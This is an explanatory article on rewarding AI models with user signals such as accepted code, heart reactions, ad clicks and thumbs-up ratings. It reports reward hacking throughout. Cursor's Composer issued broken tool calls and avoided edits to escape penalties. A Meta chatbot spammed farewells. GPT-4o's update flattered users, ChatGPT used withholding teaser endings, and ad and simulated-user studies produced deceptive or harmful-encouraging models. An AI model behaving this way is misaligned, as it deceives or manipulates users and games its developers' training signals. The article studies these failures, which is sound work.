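The same training produced two reward hacks. The team had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls (a tool call might be a command to read a file), so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Its editing rate fell sharply until the team changed the reward. A model that receives a reward of 0 for making no suggestion has a similar incentive to hold back when a suggestion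 would probably be penalized, so designers need to track how often it makes suggestions as well as how often users accept them.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. The argument is sound, but a reward built from acceptance and persistence only partly captures what users want.

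### Whether acceptance or retention tracks value

An experiment with older models suggests that retention is a better signal than acceptance. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people, mostly students, solved programming tasks for 35 minutes, some with autocomplete, some with a chatbot and some with no help. Participants accepted 5% of autocomplete suggestions from the larger of two CodeLlama models and 9% from the smaller. Yet people using the larger model, whether for autocomplete or chat, took 64 seconds less per task than those without help, while users of the smaller one took 10 seconds more. Accepted suggestions from the larger model were also more likely to still be in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. The evidence is weak, because neither the time saved nor the difference in acceptance between the two models was statistically significant.

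Acceptance and code survival can also improve by very different amounts. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) compares Google's standard Gemini model with a version fine-tuned for its engineers. By Google's figures, acceptance rose by 4.5% with the fine-tuned model, while the share of accepted code that survived into final submissions rose by 16.8%.

Retention is weaker evidence of quality than of usefulness in the moment, so a company that looks only at retention can miss bugs. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 open-source repositories for about a year. Developers and agents left 75.8% of agent-written lines unchanged, compared with 65.6% of human-written ones, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for project and file type. Bug fixes, however, changed agent-written lines at a 49% higher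 rate. Within 180 days, they had altered 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) cast doubt on that result in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They applied Xia and Miller's design to other data and found that the higher rate of corrections depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. In their main analysis, code from agents working under human supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code under most choices of method. Both studies cover code that agents submitted for whole tasks, which may differ from short completions that a developer accepts while typing.

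### Faults that stay in the code

Developers delete bad code only if they notice it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checkers on 302,600 code changes written with AI assistants. Of the issues these changes introduced, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The changes also introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. In one project, an assistant used a variable it had never defined, so the program would crash whenever that part ran. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it, and until then any measure of retention would have counted the line as a success. The study did not include human-written code for comparison, so it shows that faulty code persists, but not that AI makes faults more common.

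Developers are especially likely to keep security flaws, because insecure code often works. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers wrote better-working code when they used Copilot than when they didn't. None of them wrote a fully secure solution either way, and many did not realise this, even though they knew the researchers would assess security.

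Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, surveyed 269 people who write software, most of them professionals, about next-edit suggestions. Only 12.3% said they explicitly checked the security of suggested code, and 32.0% said they skimmed it or rarely examined it. They also tested Copilot, Cursor and two other editors on scenarios designed to provoke insecure suggestions. In one type of scenario, the editor stopped suggesting edits before a security fix was complete in 33 of 40 cases. They argue that developers take such silence to mean the job is done. If so, showing no suggestion can do harm, and a fixed reward of 0 for showing none does not reflect that harm.

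Some problems appear only across a whole project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 repositories that adopted Cursor with similar ones that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The study covers Cursor as a whole, including its agent, so it does not show what Tab contributed.

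How much suggested code developers keep also depends on how much they trust the tool. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's assistant, participants kept 39% of suggested lines unedited in the first task, 58% in the second and 66% in the third. The study suggests that participants were growing more confident in the tool. The tasks differed, so the suggestions may have suited the later ones better. Still, a company that saw only the rising figures could mistake greater trust for a better model.

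People can also keep code they do not understand. Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025) found in *Faster but Not Wiser* that Copilot improved students' performance on existing code without improving their comprehension of it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that left the editing to them. The agent helped with the first version, but its users understood their code less well and were no better prepared to extend it alone. Automatic acceptance of edits was associated with lower comprehension. The students recognised that they understood less but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

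## Meta: Love reactions and ad clicks as rewards

In 2025 Meta published two studies, one in which a team trained a chatbot on the heart reactions users give its replies, and another in which a team trained an ad-writing model on clicks. A code editor can record what happens to a suggestion after a developer accepts it, but these rewards don't record what happens after the reaction or click.

### Why Meta chose the heart

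Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one reply in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Love reactions with thumbs-up and thumbs-down by checking which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day. When the share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The team also favored Love reactions because their meaning is clear and Meta's traffic supplies enough of them.

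People who enjoy a chatbot may both give hearts and come back, so the correlation between the two does not show that earning more hearts brings users back. Training later raised the share of replies with a heart by at most 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to return, a rise that small would improve the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

### Predicting which replies get a heart

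The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart, based on the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. The training set held one million replies, and the team raised the proportion with hearts to 10% to provide enough positive examples. The team treated all replies without hearts as negative examples, although most people who like a reply leave no reaction.

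Given two later replies, one with a heart and one without, the predictor scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from recognising the type of conversation, because hearts are more common in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing. ByteDance's engineers raised the same objection to click predictors.

A stronger test used ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to get Love reactions. The team scored each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, so differences in score could come only from the replies. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions measured in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still a close match.

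The predictor gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because few users like being refused, and filtering the training data barely helped. It was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Han and colleagues therefore expected it to improve tone and style at most, and advised against using it alone to decide which model to release.

### Results at three weights

The team combined the Love predictor with two reward models trained on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In effect, training maximised

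$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\big[r_k(x,y)\big],$$

with a KL penalty, where $r_k$ is one of the three rewards, $w_k$ is its weight and $D_k$ is its own set of prompts. For each prompt the 70-billion-parameter chatbot wrote four replies, and the team used the best one to update it. Helpfulness kept a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

Meta used separate prompts for each reward, so a cheerful answer to a Love prompt was not penalized for being useless. ByteDance instead scored each list of suggestions on all its goals at once.

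The team then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love | Predicted Love score | Love reactions, live | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

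The 28% gain is solid, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 37%, and amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% gain from the smaller weight has an interval of about 1% to 19%. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is larger and the 9.7% gain could be close to zero.

Helpfulness fell at both weights. Han and colleagues report drops of 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for a score that has no natural zero. If the table gives raw scores, the gap of 0.25 at the highest weight implies that, on a typical prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. At a weight of 0.1, they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

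The safety results are harder to interpret. Violations rose by 1.4 percentage points at the lower weight, and tripling the weight did not increase them further. False refusals (refusals of harmless requests) fell by 1.1 points at the lower weight, so that version may have just refused less often. At the higher weight they fell by only 0.3 points, which does little to offset the extra violations. The paper does not give the number of test prompts. With 1,000 per version, differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The paper therefore does not establish that safety was maintained, and its claim to have maintained helpfulness is overstated.

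### A chatbot that keeps saying goodbye

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one, and the chatbot learned this pattern. In one of the paper's examples, a user sends gibberish several times and the version with the highest weight answers each message with another farewell. In another, a user greets the chatbot partway through a conversation, and the reply starts "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and then wishes the user a wonderful day. Both versions trained on Love also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

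Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at a weight of 0.3. But their appendix lists the misplaced goodbye, given in reply to a greeting, as coming from the version with a weight of 0.1, where the share of replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled. Reward hacking seems to have grown gradually with the weight, so whether only the 0.3 version counts as hacked depends on how much of it a reader will tolerate.

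The farewells explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. If an extra 2.1% of replies contained "bye" and each was twice as likely to get a heart, the total would rise by only about 2%. The rest probably came from a warmer tone, which a sentiment classifier detected. Reply length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be what the user wants. But warmth may also replace a question that would have helped more, and the study has no measure to distinguish the two cases.

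Most of the trouble in this case came from the difference between replies that earn a heart and replies that help. Overoptimisation of a faulty predictor explains less here than at Baidu, where only about half of the predicted gain appeared with real users. The predicted Love score rose by 18% and 33%, and both figures lie within the error margins of the live gains. The predictor was surely wrong about some replies, such as goodbyes in reply to gibberish, but on average it forecast hearts well.

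A goodbye also tends to end the conversation, so rewarding one kind of engagement may reduce another. Han and colleagues chose the heart because it is linked to users returning, but they report neither return rates nor conversation lengths from the A/B test. As a remedy, they propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they did not test this. It would make helpfulness a condition like those discussed for Apple's search box.

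Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), another Meta team, were more sceptical. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of their model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was engagement, but they judged predictors of user reactions unsuitable as direct rewards for RL. Thumbs-ups clustered at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common (OpenAI had similar trouble with thumbs-up data in ChatGPT). Users also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the predictor learned to score long answers above questions.

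Nie and colleagues kept two such predictors, for thumbs-ups and for continued conversation, but only to help choose examples for SFT. Their main reward came from annotators' preferences, but it could also fail. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user conversations, above the usual 50% to 65%, but a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

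They also found a possible reason why the other chatbot repeated its farewells. When they hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained copied the style of earlier turns. A chatbot that has said goodbye once may do so again for the same reason, even if the reward doesn't encourage it further.

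### Turning past ads into a reward model

Meta's advertising tool suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can accept, edit or ignore. The advertiser may run up to five versions of an ad. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called AdLlama to write versions that attract more clicks.

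Meta's data came from advertisers who had tried several human-written texts with the same image, title and targeting. Meta kept texts that had been displayed at least 2,000 times and built about seven million pairs, marking the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred. A reward model trained on these pairs picked the preferred text in only about 57% of new pairs. The reward models at ByteDance and Dianping did much better.

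Chance accounts for some of the difficulty. If two ads have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each appears 2,000 times, the worse one will have the higher recorded rate more than a third of the time. Dianping removed such pairs with a significance test, but Jiang and colleagues report no similar filter. The audiences may also have differed. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (2024) used a test on a major platform to show that delivery algorithms send different ads to different mixes of users, even during an experiment. A text can therefore get the higher rate in a pair because the algorithm showed it to a more responsive audience.

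The team started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained by SFT to imitate good rewrites. They then used RL with the usual KL penalty and a length penalty to counter a tendency towards long ads. The reward kept rising during training, but the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant, which the team attributes to overoptimisation. To choose a version from before this happened, they used a small round of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data.

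### The test with 35,000 advertisers

For ten weeks between February and April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the SFT model AdLlama was trained from. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Jiang and colleagues compared the CTR of all the ads of this kind that each advertiser created in that time, including those with no AI-written text.

AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03; 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%). Without adjusting for differences between advertisers, total clicks divided by total displays rose 13%, from 3.04% to 3.44%. Random assignment makes it fairly clear that AdLlama increased clicks, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

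Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, without creating more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the advertisers preferred AdLlama's suggestions. But the extra variations could also have raised CTR somewhat, even if the new texts were no better on average, because Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best and had more to choose from. The study does not separate this effect from that of any improvement in the texts.

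### What more ad clicks leave open

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they use CTR as a proxy for purchases and other conversions, which were too rare to train on. But they call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which is true only if the additional clicks are nearly as likely to lead to sales. Suppose 1,000 displays bring 31 clicks and 5% of those people buy. If the same number of displays brings 33 clicks, sales rise only if more than 4.7% of those people buy, so a slightly less interested audience would cancel the gain.

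The paper doesn't report whether the ads' claims were accurate, whether readers regretted clicking or buying, or how many complained or hid the ads. Accuracy was a foreseeable problem, since the paper notes that the machine-written examples used for SFT contained more invented details than the human-written ones. In simulations covered in a later section, training on audience approval made marketing text more deceptive. The field test doesn't show whether the same happened on Facebook. It supports the conclusion that RL on past clicks produced ads that more people clicked and that advertisers were willing to run.

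Hearts and ad clicks also leave out different people. Users give a heart after reading the reply, and it earns Meta nothing directly, but hearts are so rare that a small, expressive group of users shapes the tone for everyone. Ad clicks are about 30 times as common, and each text's click rate averages over thousands of readers. However, readers click before they have seen what is on offer, and clicks serve the commercial interests of both Meta and the advertiser. Advertisers approve the ad text, a safeguard that chatbot replies lack, and they should notice a false statement about their own product, but they may be content to let a flattering exaggeration stand. Readers bear the consequences, and nothing they do after clicking affects the reward.

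In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) on Baidu's advertising team measured some of what the AdLlama study left out. They trained a model to write ads, using the predicted share of displays that lead to a conversion as the reward, and added the other rewards one group at a time. In the table, semantic quality combines correctness, relevance and avoidance of risky claims.

| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions | Diversity | Semantic quality |
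|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Predicted conversions added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Diversity added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Semantic quality added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, some penalties applied to single words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but cut semantic quality by a quarter, even though conversions are closer to a sale than clicks are. Adding the quality reward restored semantic quality, but the final system kept less than a quarter of the predicted gain in conversions. Some of the lost gain may have been predictor error that would never have led to sales. All these scores come from the same rewards used in training, after 150 training steps.

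In a live test, the full system raised conversions by 9.19% over an older production model, compared with 5.25% for a version trained only by SFT. The platform's own compliance check passed 94% of the full system's texts, 83% of the SFT version's and 73% of the older model's. Wang and colleagues did not test the version without quality rewards on real users, so it is unknown how much those rewards reduced sales, if at all.

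## ChatGPT: thumbs-up data in 2025 and teaser endings in 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew that version within days because it flattered people. In March 2026 users complained that ChatGPT was ending its answers with clickbait. OpenAI has explained much of what caused the flattery, but the cause of the clickbait endings is still uncertain.

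### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the new version as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is the usual term for this excessive agreement and flattery.

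By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its chat models with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on multiple reward signals. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including the new reward based on user ratings, fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

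A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later account is more tentative and names more causes. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

### How an extra reward can tip the balance

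Ratings contain useful information. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But adding a useful signal to a reward can still make the model worse, because it reduces the influence of the other signals.

Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 less than a frank one on the primary reward but 0.5 more on predicted ratings. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the flattering reply's overall advantage is

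$$\Delta R = 0.5\,w - 0.3\,(1-w) = 0.8\,w - 0.3,$$

which is positive when $w$ is above 0.375. Under the exact solution for RL with a KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.1 on ratings cuts the odds of the flattering reply over the frank one to about a ninth of their starting value. A weight of 0.5 makes them 2.7 times as high. The primary reward prefers the frank reply by the same amount in both cases, but at the higher weight it no longer decides the outcome.

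These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the weights it gives its rewards or how it combines them. Han and colleagues saw a gradual version of the same effect at Meta, where helpfulness fell further as they raised the weight on Love reactions.

### Warnings before the launch

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers in high-stakes situations such as conversations about suicide. A model that agrees too readily with an ordinary user could pass all of these tests.

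The A/B test also looked good. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new training reward had come from the same kind of ratings, so the test could show that people liked the replies but not whether the replies were good for them.

OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, gave the clearest warning. Their list of things to check did not include sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but a few reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and launched the model because the users in the test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

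### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction in training but did not explain how it would measure that. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

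The release notes list some later changes. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a different fault, an increase in flagged content. In October OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to discourage language that could make users isolated or emotionally dependent on the assistant.

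OpenAI kept learning from user behaviour. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each request. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals including how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. A router has less opportunity to flatter users than a model that writes the reply, but it could still learn to favour whichever model flatters more.

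Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes OpenAI's statement that "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT", and lists user satisfaction among the company's goals instead. Pursuing satisfaction does not resolve the main problem of April 2025, because thumbs-up ratings were themselves a measure of satisfaction.

Users can also object to a change in a model's personality. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a few months to placate people who disliked its successor, GPT-5, then retired the older model in February 2026. Although these users were not asking for the withdrawn update, their attachment to GPT-4o shows that a company can lose goodwill by changing a model's manner, whether or not the change is an improvement.

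### Why users reward flattery

The best evidence that people rate flattery highly comes from experiments at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

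On more general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions much more often than human advisers did. That comparison covers only replies that clearly approved or disapproved (885 of 3,027 for the typical model), but other ways of counting gave the same pattern. The study used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the reward OpenAI added in April 2025 cannot have caused that version's flattery.

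The team then ran experiments on how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves as the author of one of four Reddit posts. Each read a reply that either defended the author's behaviour or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the live experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the average answers of people who got the flattering AI differed from those of people who got the critical one.

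| Measure | Written scenarios | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment to the version of the study published in *Science*. In it, 801 people read the written scenarios and were told that the reply came from either an AI or a person. Flattery again made participants surer that they were right (by 43%) and less willing to make amends (by 21%). Neither the supposed source nor the tone, whether warm or machine-like, made a significant difference. Labelling advice as AI-written or making it sound less friendly therefore seems unlikely to help much. In the earlier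 experiments, participants called the flattering AI objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so many probably did not notice the flattery.

RL can magnify a 9% difference in rated quality. In the live chat, this difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The published error margins imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a random participant with the flattering AI would give a higher rating than one with the critical AI about 59% of the time. If a pairwise reward model learned this 59% preference for flattery, it would score the flattering reply about 0.36 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no opposing reward, the exact solution would multiply the odds of the flattering reply by about 38.

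Neither experiment included a balanced AI, so the experiments do not show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. In the live chat, the team instructed one chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have given the second chatbot a low rating because it was unfair. It is also unclear how much of the change in participants' views came from flattery and how much from criticism.

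It is also hard to judge who was worse off. In the written scenarios, the forum had given an outside verdict, but in the live chat nobody checked who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel reassured. Cheng and colleagues also measured participants' intentions immediately after the exchange, not whether they later apologised. The results are still a serious problem for any company that trains on ratings, because participants gave higher marks to the AI that made them less willing to repair a relationship, including in scenarios where outsiders thought they should.

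### "You'll never believe…"

ChatGPT had long ended many replies by asking whether the user wanted more. In PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (11 March 2026), a returning user was relieved that it had stopped asking questions such as "Would you like to know more about how Tailscale could work" with a home computer setup. Other users were already complaining about a new kind of ending.

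MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* collected examples from a Reddit discussion of 7 March 2026. In one, a user had asked about the wolf cut, a shaggy hairstyle, and ChatGPT ended its answer by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, without saying what it was. A programmer who started an *Ask HN* thread on the technology forum Hacker News had also noticed hints of danger in the endings. Older versions had listed related topics, but GPT-5.3 offered "two small tweaks" that would supposedly prevent the user's coding tool from leaving half of an old system behind.

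These endings serve the same purpose as the suggested questions that Baidu and ByteDance show under an answer, but they are part of the answer, and the user accepts by typing a reply. A teaser hides what the user will get, which a plain offer would name, so the user can't judge whether it is worth having. A teaser can also make the answer worse by leaving out information, such as the stylists' mistake, which ChatGPT could have named in one sentence.

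Suppose 20% of users send another message after a complete answer that ends with a plain offer of further help, and 30% do so after an answer that leaves out one useful sentence and hints at it. Training that rewards further messages would favour the second answer, but 70% of the users who received it would never see the missing sentence, and the rest would see it only after sending another message.

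On 16 March OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI wrote that it "improves follow-up tone and reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", citing as examples "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The first phrase can also introduce an ordinary offer, so the update seems to have covered more than clickbait. TechRadar's journalist, who had earlier published instructions for switching the teasers off, noticed a difference the next day. OpenAI gave no figures for how common teasers had been or how much they decreased.

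The release notes for the following months do not mention follow-up offers again. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make its answers shorter and better paced, with fewer bullet points. After GPT-5.6 arrived in July, a high-school teacher who subscribes to ChatGPT objected to "forced follow-up suggestions" in a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Serious Report*. This is only one complaint, so it doesn't show how common the problem was.

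### Possible causes of the teasers

Training on engagement is an obvious possible cause of the teasers, because a reward for continued conversation would be expected to produce them. TechRadar described them as designed to keep users talking for as long as possible. But OpenAI gave no cause when it announced the March update, and it has not published the rewards it used for GPT-5.3. The only evidence for this explanation is that the behaviour fits the suspected reward, and other causes could have produced the same endings.

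One possible explanation is a change to the system prompt. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, by a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for this. On 16 March the ChatGPT website still ended its answers to "How can I rake my yard?" with clickbait, and on 17 March it did not. The researcher also put the question to GPT-5 models 450 times without a system prompt, and no answer contained a teaser. Nor did any of 864 answers to varied questions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. Judging by users' posts, the teasers appeared in several ChatGPT models at about the same time and then disappeared from all of them, which is easier to explain by a shared prompt than by separate training.

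The 450 clean answers are good evidence that the models rarely wrote teasers without a prompt. If each answer had a 0.7% chance of containing one, all 450 would have been clean less than 5% of the time. The timing is weaker evidence, as the researcher acknowledges, because it depends on when people happened to post.

OpenAI does adjust ChatGPT's manner through the prompt. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational with what it called a "Personality System Prompt Update". OpenAI did not specify in its 16 March announcement whether it had changed the prompt or retrained the model. A purported ChatGPT prompt that users extracted and posted online bans closing phrases such as "would you like me to" and "if you want, I can".

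A prompt could have triggered the teasers without being their only cause. In the same tests, models with no system prompt differed widely in how often they offered extra help. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 71% of its answers, GPT-5.3 in 19% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 6%. Some models had evidently learned to make offers during training, and a badly worded instruction may have turned plain offers into teasers. The researcher also says that something learned in RL may have made this easy.

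OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a combined effect of a prompt and a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as common in those responses as in others.

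As training went on, goblins became more common even without the Nerdy prompt, partly because OpenAI reused generated answers as training examples. Someone who tested the model without the prompt might still have seen few goblins and wrongly concluded that training had nothing to do with them. The article does not mention teasers, and the reward it describes was for style, not engagement, but it shows why the absence of teasers without a prompt cannot rule out a cause in training.

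The teasers may also have been a side effect of a reasonable aim. OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (3 March 2026), that the model reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and made conversation more fluid. A model that has learned or been instructed to avoid dead ends needs some way to invite a reply. The web text that language models learn from is full of headlines that invite clicks by withholding information, so a model could have picked up the style without being rewarded for engagement. This would explain the teasers in GPT‑5.3 better than those in the older models that reportedly changed at the same time.

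Engagement could have played a part even if the prompt was the direct cause. Companies can test several prompts on live users and keep the one that brings the most messages or the best ratings. This selects for engagement without training the model, much as GitHub selects among finished models by how much code developers keep. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI chose its prompt this way.

### What an outside audit can show

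Researchers outside the companies have started to catalogue such behaviour. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, examines manipulation in chatbots, especially those used for companionship or emotional support. Dark patterns are deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel.

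The team investigated how dark patterns that earlier research had documented in other technologies might carry over to chatbots, according to the abstract on the Social Science Research Council's website. Developments Today's *Researchers argue chatbot manipulation deserves its own design vocabulary* reports that the team identified 37 patterns after examining systems including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Character.AI. Chatbots have features that older websites lacked, such as memory of earlier conversations, human-like cues and emotional responsiveness. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes the concern that companies use people's desire for connection to keep them paying, sharing data and chatting.

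A catalogue like this can show that a kind of manipulation occurs and define it so that other researchers can count it. The number of patterns does not measure how often users meet them or how much harm they do. The catalogue also can't identify their causes. An auditor who sees a teaser can't tell whether a designer asked for it, a reward for engagement produced it or the model copied it from the web, although the word "design" suggests that someone chose it. Joshi and colleagues attribute the risks of chatbots both to the underlying models and to choices about the interface.

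Outsiders can narrow down the causes by running the same model with and without a system prompt, as the future Apollo researcher did, or by repeating a fixed set of questions every day and recording when the answers change. Linking a habit to a particular reward takes more access. OpenAI found the source of the goblins by comparing the reward scores of answers with and without the word, and by tracking how often the word appeared during training. An outside auditor would need such scores, or a version of the model trained without the suspected reward, to link teasers to a reward.

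## Experiments with simulated users and audiences

Several teams have used simulated users to test whether a reward causes harmful habits in a model, because testing on real people would mean waiting for some of them to come to harm. Simulated users are language models instructed to play people and give feedback. The researchers decide how many of these users are easily influenced, and they can count harmful replies directly. But they also write the users' tastes into the instructions, so the experiments show the effect of training on a certain kind of feedback, but not how often real people give it.

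### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants permission to drink, gamble, steal or the like | Encouragement | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
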